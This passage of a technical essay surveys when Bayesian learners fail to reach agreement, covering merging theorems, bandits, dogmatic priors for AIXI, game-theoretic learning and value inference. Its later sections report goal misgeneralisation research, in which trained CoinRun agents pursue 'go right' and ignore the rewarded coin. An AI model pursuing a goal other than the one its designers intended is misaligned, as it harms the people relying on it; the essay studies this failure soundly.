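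Disagreement can therefore return after a long period of agreement. Acemoglu and colleagues show that, with small enough doubts, near-agreement can last as long as we like, which would be long enough for many practical decisions.

They also find that the shape of the doubts matters. Suppose L's doubts centre on a share of 0.7 and M's on 0.9, there is a leak, and the lamp flashes at 70% of readings. That share is 0.2 from what M expected with a leak and 0.6 from what M expected without one. If M's doubts follow a bell curve, the evidence for a leak grows without bound as the doubts shrink, and the engineers agree in the limit. If the density of M's doubts instead falls with the square of the distance, the evidence favours a leak by only 3², or 9 to 1, however small the doubts become, and M's probability of a leak stops at 0.9. Such heavy tails can arise when someone is unsure how reliable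 their own estimate of reliability is.

Further flashes can make a leak seem less likely. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors who find radioactive residue at a few sites and suspect a secret weapons programme, but who would start to suspect their instruments if they found it everywhere in the country. A weaker version of the result holds even if more flashes never count against a leak.

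Learners may also keep disagreeing when they are unsure what they observed. A glimpse of the lamp might raise the probability that it flashed to 0.8, not 1. Richard Jeffrey's rule covers such cases by averaging the conditional probabilities for each possible observation, weighted by the new probabilities of those observations. *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics* (Huttegger, 2015) extends the merging theorem to some uncertain evidence, but finds that lasting rational disagreement can be expected in many other situations. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, set out Huttegger's conditions for merging, which include that the learners give the possible observations the same probabilities at each stage and that no learner expects its own probabilities to drift in a known direction.

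### When each learner rules out what the other expects

Nielsen and Stewart also generalise the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to learners who only partly agree about what is possible. Any distribution P splits into a part that is absolutely continuous with respect to Q and a part that lives entirely on events to which Q gives probability zero:

P = δ × P_shared + (1 − δ) × P_excluded

The number δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much of P's opinion Q allows for. Under the "consensus-or-polarization law", P gives probability δ to merging strongly with Q and probability 1 − δ to polarising, meaning that the total variation distance between them approaches 1. P gives probability 0 to any other outcome, such as a distance that settles at 0.6 or oscillates forever.

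The law assumes that Q gives positive probability to every finite record that P does. The learners must keep all their evidence as it accumulates, and an endless record must settle every event in question, which it does not do for the leak. Their probabilities must be countably additive, and their conditional probabilities must meet some technical conditions.

The proof treats P as if the flip of a coin with bias δ had determined which of its two parts applies. If the shared part applies, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem guarantees merging. If the excluded part applies, some event has probability 1 under that part and 0 under Q, and no evidence can change either probability.

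Learner A, who allows every heads rate, gave itself a 50% chance of merging with learner C, who excludes rates above 0.5. This follows from the law, because half of A's prior lies on rates that C excludes. The law also implies that A is certain the two will polarise if they don't merge. But polarised learners can still make almost the same predictions about each toss. If the true rate is 0.51, A settles there and C settles at 0.50, so their predictions differ by only 0.01, even though they completely disagree about whether the long-run share of heads exceeds one half.

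Vovk objected that the original theorem fails when each forecaster gives a one-in-a-million chance to something the other rules out. The law partly answers this objection because it allows for degrees, so each forecaster can still give merging a probability of 0.999999. But these are the forecasters' own probabilities, which can be as mistaken as D's and E's certainty that they would merge.

Nielsen and Stewart argue that rationality can't require learners to agree about what is possible, since such a rule would need to specify whose opinion to match. Learners also can't give every possibility some weight, because no prior can give positive probability to every point in a continuum. The philosopher John Earman suggested that agreement about what to rule out may be part of what makes a group of people a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart reply that this would make the claim true by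 definition, without showing that any real group meets the condition.

### How common is a failure to merge?

Miller and Sanchirico (1997), in *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, asked what happens if two learners' priors are drawn at random. A prior over endless sequences of 0s and 1s amounts to a table that gives, for every finite sequence of digits seen so far, the probability that the next digit is 1. A simple way to draw a prior at random is to choose each entry in the table independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

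Two such learners have no chance of merging, even weakly. Whatever one learner forecasts, the other's entry has at most a 10% chance of falling within 0.05 of it. The chance of this happening 100 times in a row is at most 10^−100, and merging would require it to happen at every step from some point on. Miller and Sanchirico prove the same for many other ways of drawing priors. Their result holds if, along every sequence, the entries either don't cluster around particular values, or are nearly independent when far apart and keep varying from one learner to another. With probability 1, each learner also rules out everything the other considers possible.

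An obvious objection is that nobody gets their prior by drawing its entries independently. A learner with such a prior learns nothing from the past, so even a million 0s in a row don't affect its next forecast. The theorem also covers a population of people who are each certain of a different heads rate, and they never learn from tosses either. It doesn't cover a population of learners like A and B, with various Beta priors. Their forecasts all approach the observed share of heads, so their entries cluster along any sequence where that share converges.

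Similar doubts apply to Freedman's theorem about typical pairs of priors and truths, which defines "typical" topologically. Neither theorem shows how often people, or the machines they build, hold priors that prevent agreement. Miller and Sanchirico accept that the right notion of a random prior is open to debate. Their main conclusion, that Bayes' rule alone doesn't produce agreement, is more modest and seems right. Anyone who expects agreement must therefore rely on substantive assumptions about priors, which Miller and Sanchirico recommend basing on experiments with people.

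### What would restore agreement?

J and K need a richer list of hypotheses. Suppose each adds a heads rate of 0.5, with one millionth of the weight it gives to the rate it would otherwise settle on. On average, the weight on 0.5 equals the weight on J's 0.3 after about 160 tosses and the weight on K's 0.6 after about 680. With more tosses, both learners become nearly certain that the coin is fair. But adding hypotheses helps only if they include the kind that was missing. Grünwald and van Ommen's learner already had 51 degrees of polynomial to choose from. It needed a hypothesis in which the noise varies from place to place, which polynomials of higher degree would not have supplied.

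L and M need to calibrate the lamp by testing it where they already know whether there is a leak. Suppose the tests show that it flashes on 60% of readings when there is a leak and 30% when there isn't. Each flash then doubles the odds of a leak, and each reading without a flash multiplies them by 4/7. After 100 readings with 60 flashes, both engineers would favour a leak by about 200 million to 1. They would still have to agree that the lamp works the same in use as in the tests, and any doubt about that could eventually make them disagree again.

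Learners who rule out each other's expectations need some overlap, which adds very little to their log loss if each can write down the other's prior. Suppose Q moves 1% of its weight to P's prior. On any record, however long, Q's total log loss can then exceed that of its old forecasts by at most ln(1/0.99), or 0.01 nats. The change also makes P certain that the two will merge. Stewart and Nielsen describe a group version by Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld. If every opinion in a group is a mixture of the same finite set of opinions, and none rules out anything that another allows, the whole group merges at a common pace.

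Learners with overlapping lists can still agree on a false answer. If J and K each give 1% of their weight to the other's two rates and the coin is fair, 0.6 is the closest rate to the truth on both lists. On average, it overtakes J's 0.3 after about 70 tosses, and both learners become certain that the coin lands heads 60% of the time.

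## What if each learner's actions decide what it sees?

The merging theorems assume that all learners see the same data. A learner that takes actions partly chooses its own data, because it sees what its actions lead to but not what the alternatives would have led to. It can therefore hold a false belief forever if the belief makes it avoid the one action whose result would refute it.

### Two slot machines

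Suppose learners R and S each choose between two slot machines, where each pull pays 1 or nothing. Both learners know that the left machine pays on 50% of pulls. The right machine pays on 70%, but neither learner knows this. R has the prior that learner A had for the coin, Beta(1,1), so R expects the right machine to pay on 50% of pulls. S has learner B's prior, Beta(1,99), and expects it to pay on 1%. Both maximise their expected total payments, but value a payment 1% less for each pull they must wait for it. Statisticians call this kind of problem a two-armed bandit.

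By S's estimate, one pull of the right machine costs 0.49. The pull would also provide information, but S considers that almost worthless. Even if a single pull revealed the exact rate, S would expect to gain only

99 × ∫ (1 − x)^99 dx = 99 × 0.5^100 / 100 ≈ 8 × 10^−31

where the integral runs from 0.5 to 1. It equals the average amount by which S expects the rate to exceed 0.5, counting lower rates as zero. The factor 99 is the discounted value of receiving 1 on every later pull. So S pulls left, learns nothing about the right machine, and faces the same choice again.

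With the same prior, learner B nearly agreed with A after a thousand tosses. S never collects the data that would correct it, so its soft bias works like a restriction bias.

R tries the right machine first because it expects to lose nothing by doing so and may learn something. It will probably discover the higher rate. But if the first four pulls pay nothing, R's estimate falls to 1/6. Another pull would then cost 1/3 in expectation, while even perfect information would be worth only about 0.26, so R would give up on the right machine for good by then. Four losses in a row have a probability of 0.8%, so even R has at least that chance of settling permanently on the worse machine.

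### The dogmatic prior

Giving every possibility some weight doesn't prevent this. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had defined earlier. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It uses a universal prior, which gives some weight to every computable environment, and chooses actions that maximise its expected discounted reward. A policy is a rule that specifies an action for every possible history.

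Take any computable policy π, such as always pulling left. Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture of environments, and define a new environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever. The "dogmatic" prior combines the two:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

This is still a universal prior, because every computable environment keeps some weight. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to every observation, so the odds between them stay at 1 to ε. With ε = 0.01, the agent remains 99% sure that departing from π would be disastrous. It therefore values departing at no more than 0.0099, on a scale where 1 means the maximum reward at every step. An agent that expects more than 0.01 from π never departs from it, so it would pull left forever even if the right machine paid every time.

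Learners F and G agreed on a million digits before the informative one arrived. Here the agent sees the informative observation only if it takes a particular action, which it has a strong reason to avoid.

The same change of prior would hardly affect a pure predictor. Leike and Hutter calculate that the dogmatic prior's reference machine can run the ordinary machine's programs after reading at most log₂(1/ε) extra bits, rounded up. For ε = 0.01 that is seven bits, so a predictor would lose at most 4.9 nats more on a record of any length. An agent can lose half the available reward at every step forever because of the same seven bits.

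Leike and Hutter also describe a task in which the agent gets a reward of 1 for each digit it predicts correctly. If the agent is dogmatic about a policy that gets every third digit right, it averages 1/3, while random guessing would average 1/2. AIXI succeeds at this task if it cares only about the next reward, because the threat of future misery then doesn't affect it.

Even if nobody would choose a dogmatic prior, S's quite ordinary prior leads to the same result. Leike and Hutter agree that the dogmatic prior's machine is unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a short translator to and from some reference machine only raises the question of whether that machine is natural.

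### Learning on-policy and off-policy

If the dogmatic agent's prior gives the true environment positive weight, its estimate of the value of its own policy still converges to the true value with probability 1. This is called on-policy convergence, and it follows from applying the merging theorems to the data that the policy produces. For example, an agent that always pulls left learns that pulling left yields a reward of 0.5.

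Off-policy learning means following one policy while learning the value of another. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of Q-learning, which typically estimates the value of the best policy while following a different one. Such methods usually rely on visiting every situation many times, which a dogmatic agent does not do.

Suppose one agent is dogmatic about always pulling left and another about always pulling right. Both will forecast their own payments correctly, but each will remain nearly certain that switching to the other's policy would be disastrous, and nothing in its experience will count against this.

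### Players who must predict each other

In a game, each player's environment includes other players who are also learning. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied games that the same players repeat forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees every move and starts with beliefs about the others' strategies. If these beliefs contain a grain of truth, players who maximise their expected payoffs eventually play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only its own strategy.

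The argument has two main steps. First, merging makes each player's forecasts of the actual play accurate. Second, each player chooses a best reply to its forecasts, so when those forecasts are nearly correct, its choice is nearly a best reply to what the others do.

The condition is hard to satisfy because each player's strategy depends on its beliefs about the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose they play repeatedly, and each believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. Whatever probabilities the players give to the possible rounds, their best replies have this same form, so their beliefs contain a grain of truth. They end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

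This fails if the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that the best reply is then no longer among the strategies the players consider. Adding the missing reply may not help, because it changes the other player's beliefs and therefore that player's best reply, which may now be missing from the first player's list (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*). A solution needs a set of strategies that already contains the best replies to beliefs about which strategies in the set the other players are using.

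### Why optimal players are hard to predict

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ. A player who could predict the other's choices would win every round, but they can't both win. So if neither randomises, at least one must fail to predict the other or to use the prediction.

John Nachbar developed this conflict into general impossibility theorems, published in 1997 and 2005. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise them as four conditions that no set of strategies can satisfy together in games like matching pennies:

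- Players learn to predict each other.
- Simple changes to a strategy in the set, such as renaming its actions, give another strategy in the set.
- For every strategy that randomises, the set contains a deterministic one that always picks an action to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best reply in the set.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young found another obstacle in 2001. A rational player randomises only if its best actions have exactly equal expected values. Adding a small random amount to each payoff makes an exact tie almost impossible, so the players stop randomising. They then almost never learn to predict each other or reach a Nash equilibrium. This seems more worrying for real players, whose payoffs rarely tie exactly.

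### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues avoid Nachbar's theorem by giving all the players access to the same "reflective oracle". A player can ask it whether a program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, even if the program consults the oracle. The oracle must answer correctly when the probability is above or below p, but may answer randomly when it equals p.

Random answers let the oracle handle programs designed to contradict it. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be false. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the oracle's rules permit a random answer in that case.

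A player can use the oracle to choose between heads and tails. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

½ × (V(heads) − V(tails) + 1)

where V is the expected value of each choice, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then asks whether this probability is greater than one half. If one choice is better, the answer identifies it. If they tie, the oracle randomises in a way that keeps the players' predictions of each other consistent.

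The set of strategies that a program can carry out with the oracle includes every computable strategy and a best reply to suitable priors over the whole set. Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply because some of the set's randomising strategies have no deterministic counterpart, which violates the third condition. Foster and Young's result doesn't apply because the set is countable, so payoffs can't vary by arbitrary real amounts.

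Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the 2016 paper's three authors, say that the earlier paper neither formulated nor proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem entirely correctly. They supply the missing proof for Bayesian players in known repeated games. No computer can reproduce a reflective oracle exactly, but for some of these oracles, a program can produce estimates that converge to the right answers, although it can never determine how close they are.

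The larger difficulty is that every player must use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify, although they suggest it might suit members of a common culture. The oracle influences how players choose when their options tie, so sharing it means sharing part of an inductive bias. That is a big concession if the aim is to explain how learners with different biases come to agree.

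Meulemans and colleagues extend the approach to agents that also predict their own actions and treat those actions as evidence about similar agents. If two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma once, each should defect according to classical game theory. But an agent that expects its copy to choose as it does can reasonably cooperate, because both do better if they cooperate than if they defect. With a grain of truth, these agents converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call subjective embedded equilibria, which need not be Nash equilibria. Agents that predict accurately can therefore still play differently, because they can differ in what they infer from their own choices.

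### Beliefs that play never tests

Players can predict everything that happens and still be wrong about what would happen if they acted differently. The economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine named this outcome self-confirming equilibrium. Each player chooses the best strategy given its beliefs, which fit everything it observes but may be wrong about moves that nobody makes. Learner S is a one-player example.

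Kalai and Lehrer's players know their own payoffs and see every move, so their play still comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium. Players without that knowledge may not reach a similar result. Leike and colleagues describe two dogmatic agents who play matching pennies without knowing the game. The first repeats heads, heads, tails and wins 2/3 of the rounds, while the second always shows heads and wins 1/3. Either could win every round against the other's fixed pattern, but each expects a disaster if it changes its own.

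### Making a learner explore

One remedy is to make the learner try actions it considers inferior. If the right machine pays on 70% of the pulls that S observes, S needs about 245 pulls before its estimate exceeds 0.5. How long this takes depends heavily on the method used to make S try that machine.

| How S gets data on the right machine | Approximate number of pulls |
|---|---|
| Watches another learner pull it every time | 245 |
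| Tries it on a random 5% of pulls | 4,900 |
| Tries it on pull n with probability 1/√n | 15,000 |
| Tries it on pull n with probability 1/n | 10^106 |
| Uses Thompson sampling | More than 6 × 10^29 |

If S had been right about the machine, following the 5% rule would make it lose about 0.025 per pull forever. Exploring less often over time reduces the average loss towards zero, but if the rate of exploration falls too fast, learning becomes hopelessly slow. Leike and Hutter discuss a more general method, Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, which adds exploration to a Bayesian agent. On average over time, the agent's value approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever universal prior it uses.

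Thompson sampling draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior, acts for a while as if it were true, then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that players who use it over their class of environments approach a Nash equilibrium in unknown computable games, even if the players don't know at first that others exist. But the guarantee holds only in the limit and can be useless in practice. S assigns a probability of only 0.5^99 to the right-hand machine being better. If S draws a new hypothesis before every pull, it will take about 6 × 10^29 pulls on average to try that machine even once.

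The method overcomes the dogmatic prior much faster. With ε = 0.01, the agent draws an environment other than the disaster environment about once in a hundred draws, which gives it a chance to depart from its policy. A single reward above zero after departing would refute the disaster hypothesis.

Exploration is safest in environments that allow recovery from every mistake. In these environments, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, the average reward that Thompson sampling loses relative to the best policy shrinks to zero. Even an ordinary Bayesian agent eventually acts optimally if it can get from any situation to any other, the next situation depends only on the present one and the agent's action, and the agent's patience grows without limit. But S would have to be patient enough to look at least 6 × 10^31 pulls ahead for the information from one pull to be worth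 0.49, even if that pull revealed the exact rate.

### When mistakes are permanent

Suppose pressing a button would either raise a learner's reward from 0.5 to 0.7 per step forever or reduce it to zero forever. A patient learner should press it only if it thinks the chance of disaster is below about 29%. One learner puts the chance at 10% and presses it, while another puts it at 50% and refuses. The second learner never finds out whether the button is safe, and the first finds out only after pressing it, when a disaster can't be undone.

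A learner that is guaranteed to approach the best policy in every environment must eventually press such buttons. If it pressed 100 of them, each with an independent 1% chance of disaster, it would have a 37% chance of surviving. A learner that meets disaster still satisfies the guarantee, because every policy then earns zero. Leike and Hutter similarly note that an agent can meet this standard by entering a trap. They add that BayesExp must take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. When mistakes are permanent, exploring until all the learners agree can be worse than letting them disagree.

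Learning from a demonstrator avoids some of this risk. If R and S pool their records, they have one shared stream again, and the merging theorems can apply. But the demonstrator must have tried the relevant actions, so a record of someone who always pulls left won't help S. The learner must also believe that the same actions would have the same results for it. A dogmatic agent could watch others pull right safely and still expect a disaster from doing the same.

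Demonstrations can also mislead a learner who doesn't know why the demonstrator acted. Suppose the right machine pays on 90% of pulls when a hidden light is on and 10% when it is off, and the light is on half the time. A demonstrator who sees the light and pulls only when it is on succeeds 90% of the time. A learner who copies the pulls without seeing the light succeeds only 50% of the time. Where mistakes are fatal, the record must include the demonstrators who failed, because survivors' records alone would make every button look safe.

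## If two learners predict alike, must they value alike?

Two learners that pool all their records can come to predict alike and still act against each other. The merging theorems compare only probabilities, but a learner's choices also depend on its utility function U, which scores each outcome by how much the learner wants it. If P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o after action a, the expected utility of a is

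EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. Suppose one learner has the utility function U, another has −U, and both have the same P. The best action for one is then the worst for the other, as with the two learners who wanted heads and tails from the same coin. No merging theorem rules this out.

If two learners start with different fixed utility functions, it is unsurprising that they can predict alike and still value different things. But people acquire many of their values from experience, and training changes what an AI system pursues. A learner may also try to find out what someone else wants. In these cases, shared data might bring values together, as it does predictions.

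### When the data don't depend on the value

Let v be the value in question, such as what a teacher wants, and let θ be whatever determines the probabilities of the data. Suppose that once θ is given, the data x don't depend on v:

p(x | θ, v) = p(x | θ)

Bayes' rule then gives

p(θ, v | x) ∝ p(x | θ) × p(θ) × p(v | θ)

The data affect only the first factor, which doesn't contain v. So for any given θ, as *The Bayesian Way* (2025) puts it, the data add nothing to prior knowledge about v. Averaging over θ gives

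p(v | x) = ∫ p(v | θ) × p(θ | x) dθ

If the learner is consistent, its posterior for θ concentrates on the true value θ₀. Provided that p(v | θ) varies continuously near θ₀, it follows that

p(v | x) → p(v | θ₀)

The limit is part of the prior, so two learners that started with different opinions about v given θ₀ will still have them after unlimited data. Their forecasts depend only on p(x | θ) and p(θ), so learners that share both predict every observation identically from the start.

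For example, learners T and W watch a shopper choose between an expensive brand and a cheap one with an environmental label. They want to know whether the shopper cares about price or about the environment, and at first consider these equally probable. The shopper buys the cheap brand on either 90% or 50% of visits. T is sure that a shopper who cares about price would buy it on 90% of visits, and thinks that one who cares about the environment is equally likely to have either rate. W assumes the same with the two motives swapped. Both give the 90% rate a prior probability of 0.75, so their forecasts never differ. If the rate is 90%, T ends with a probability of 2/3 that the shopper cares about price, and W ends with 1/3. If it is 50%, T becomes certain that the shopper cares about the environment, and W becomes certain that the shopper cares about price.

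The engineers who disagreed about a gas leak were in the same position, with the leak as v and the lamp's flash rate as θ. In both cases the data change opinions about v only through links already in the prior. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, show that a prior can identify a parameter that is unidentified without one. That doesn't help T and W agree, because their priors contain different links. They need data that depend on v directly, such as what the shopper does when the cheap brand has no label.

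### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, the goals "reach the coin" and "go right" fit every level equally well. Two Bayesian learners that start by giving the coin goal probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 will therefore still give it those probabilities after 100,000 levels.

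Now suppose someone moves the coin in one level, and what happens there has a probability of 0.99 under the coin goal and 0.01 under the other. The first learner's odds for the coin goal rise from 1/9 to 11, a probability of 0.92. A second such level raises it to 0.999. Even a learner that started at one in a million would reach 0.99 after four such levels.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tried this with neural networks in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that it earns more reward. Their agent played 100,000 different levels over 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its abilities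 in situations unlike its training but pursues a goal other than the one that earned it reward in training.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for agents to cope with coins anywhere.

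Success rates can overstate how well an agent has learned to seek the coin, because an agent running to the right often touches it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline that took no account of the coin got it in 55.50%. The agent's skill at avoiding hazards could explain the small difference, and the agent was also seen running straight past coins.

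The original experiments also show two learners learning different goals from the same experience. The network had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward, and the two shared most of their layers. The critic gave its highest estimates when the character was next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable, and the actor ran the character through it all 114 times it got there. An actor with the critic's goal would have stopped at the wall.

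In another test, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training made colour more important than shape, so the choice must have come from the agent's inductive bias. Whether it was a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things.

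A learner can keep the wrong goal even when its training data contain evidence against it. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large. A Bayesian learner would have dropped the corner hypothesis after a few contrary examples. The network probably kept it because heading for the corner still earned most of the reward. Curriculum designers may therefore need to ensure that pursuing the wrong goal loses substantial reward, as well as providing evidence that the goal is wrong.

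Such agents may also not have goals at all, since the same behaviour can fit several descriptions. Langosco and colleagues propose a test that compares how probable a path is under a mixture of goal-seeking agents and under a mixture of arbitrary rules for choosing moves. On artificial paths in a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location came from a goal-seeking agent, but only 0.07 for a path that moved at random until it met a memorised route. The test requires a prior over goals, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

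### Can a machine infer values from behaviour?

Designers can have a machine watch people and work out what they want, rather than reward the machine directly. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. People make mistakes, so the machine has to infer both a reward function R, which scores what the person cares about, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) suppose that a machine already knows what a person would do in every situation, so it has nothing more to learn by watching. They prove that any reward function still fits the behaviour when combined with a suitable planner. For example, someone who buys coffee every morning might like coffee and choose well, dislike coffee and always choose the worst option, or want nothing and act from habit. All three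 explanations predict that the person will buy coffee tomorrow. Asking the person doesn't show which is right, because the answer is also behaviour, and someone who always chooses the worst option could choose a false answer.

The usual remedy when many hypotheses fit the data is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward function, and argue that this doesn't help:

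- Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the person's behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than a description of that behaviour.
- A few extra instructions turn such a description into a pair that fits. One example is a reward for doing exactly what the person does, combined with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward. These useless explanations are therefore among the simplest.
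- Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner do the opposite leaves behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. The person's true values are about as simple as their exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true explanation is probably more complex than the useless ones, because it has to specify the person's biases in detail. For example, it would have to include the fact that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and that the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. As with the universal prior, the argument also depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make the true explanation the shortest.

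People infer each other's preferences and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they did not learn these from observation. If so, people agree about what someone wants partly because they have similar inductive biases. A machine without those biases could predict people perfectly and still misjudge what would help them. Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion seems right, though it leaves open how much a machine would need to be told.

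### Which reward functions does the evidence separate?

Even a machine that knows exactly how a person plans may fail to identify the person's reward function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which reward functions remain possible after unlimited data of several kinds. Some of these data come from people who make errors with "Boltzmann" noise, which means they choose the better option more often when its advantage is larger. At one noise level, a person comparing two stretches of behaviour prefers the better one 73% of the time if it is worth 1 more, and 95% if it is worth 3 more.

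| What the machine sees | Changes to the reward function that it can't detect |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every situation | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Choices with Boltzmann noise in every situation | Bonuses for entering a situation that leaving it cancels; shifts between an action's possible results that keep the average the same |
| Error-free comparisons of stretches of behaviour | At least multiplying all rewards by a positive number, and any change for impossible events |
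| The same comparisons with Boltzmann noise | Any change for impossible events |

The noisy comparisons are more informative than the error-free ones because the error rates depend on how much better one option is. Inferring that difference from the error rates requires the noise to have exactly the assumed form, which real people's errors probably don't.

Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the machine will act in the same environment and only needs to find the best actions there, because the same actions are best under most of the remaining reward functions. The ambiguity causes problems when the environment changes. Suppose an action has two possible results, each with a probability of 50%. One reward function gives 1 for either result, and another gives 101 for the first and −99 for the second. Both average 1, so no choices in this environment can distinguish them. If the first result's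 probability rises to 60%, the action is still worth 1 under the first function but 21 under the second. If it falls to 40%, the action is worth −19 under the second function.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. For any action whose results have different probabilities in the new environment, some reward function fits all the old data and gives that action any average reward we like. The proof requires rewards that can depend on an action's result as well as on the action. It covers both kinds of choice in the table, but not the noisy comparisons, which leave open only the rewards for impossible events. (Those events may become possible in the new environment.)

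They suggest collecting data from several environments, which works for the same reason as moving the coin. If T and W's shopper had also shopped in a store where the cheap brand had no label, the choices there could have shown whether the shopper cared about price or the environment. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that watching a person in more environments doesn't necessarily solve the planner problem, because the reversed explanation fits the behaviour in every environment.

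### Do learners that predict alike share concepts?

Telling the learner which goal is meant would be an easier way to separate "reach the coin" from "go right", but it works only if the learner has a concept of a coin. Agreement in prediction doesn't guarantee this. A model explains what it observes using latent variables, which are unobserved quantities such as a tossed coin's probability of heads, and two learners can make identical predictions with different latent variables.

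Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one learner's latent variable must be translatable into another's. Their learners, Alice and Bob, agree on the probabilities of two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation, meaning that X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent's value is known. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Bob's latent is guaranteed to determine Alice's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if Alice's also satisfies redundancy, meaning that X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own. They call a latent that meets both conditions natural.

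Anything that can be worked out from either observation alone is information the two observations share. Bob's latent accounts for everything they share, so it must contain that information. For the converse, Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. Likewise, he could use X₂. So if Alice's latent is a function of any latent Bob could use, it must be a function of each observation separately. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent therefore determines the other.

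An essay also titled *Natural Latents* gives a simple example. One artist draws green and purple lines, then sends a copy without the purple ones to a second artist, who adds new purple lines. The green lines are a natural latent because they are visible in either picture and the purple lines in one reveal nothing about the other. Temperature is an approximate natural latent for a gas at equilibrium, since any moderately large region gives nearly the same estimate.

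The theorem holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately. Suppose someone tosses a coin with an unknown heads rate 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, and Alice's concept is "the first batch was mostly heads". The second batch almost always reveals whether that is true, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that knowing the coin's heads rate then leaves at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the answer.

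But the result assumes that Alice and Bob agree exactly about the two observations, while merging makes learners agree only in the limit. Suppose Alice is certain that two files are blank, while Bob thinks there is a 0.1% chance that they both contain the same random string of a million binary digits. If Alice is right, the KL divergence of Bob's forecast is only 0.001 nats. Yet Bob has a natural latent, the content of the string, that carries about 1,000 bits on average by his probabilities, and Alice has nothing corresponding to it.

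Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one exists only if the observations are independent given something that each of them determines. And concepts that match in training can stop matching later. On CoinRun's training levels, the position of the coin and the place where the level ends determine each other. A latent that determines one determines the other, so a translation that works perfectly in training could turn "coin" into "end of the level".

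### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation extends this idea from a single shared latent to a whole system of concepts. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains it with the example of an information desk where clerks keep notebooks, each labelled with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, a clerk must fetch every notebook labelled with any of them. The best system minimises how much text the clerk has to fetch.

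*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) works through a small case in which a fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then chosen from two on that topic. Storing the words separately takes 2 bits each. A question about the first two words then requires 4 bits, although they contain only 3 bits of information, because both include the topic. Storing the topic once, labelled for all three words, leaves 1 bit for each word, and the question requires 3 bits. If the topic is labelled for only the second and third words, the question requires 4 bits again.

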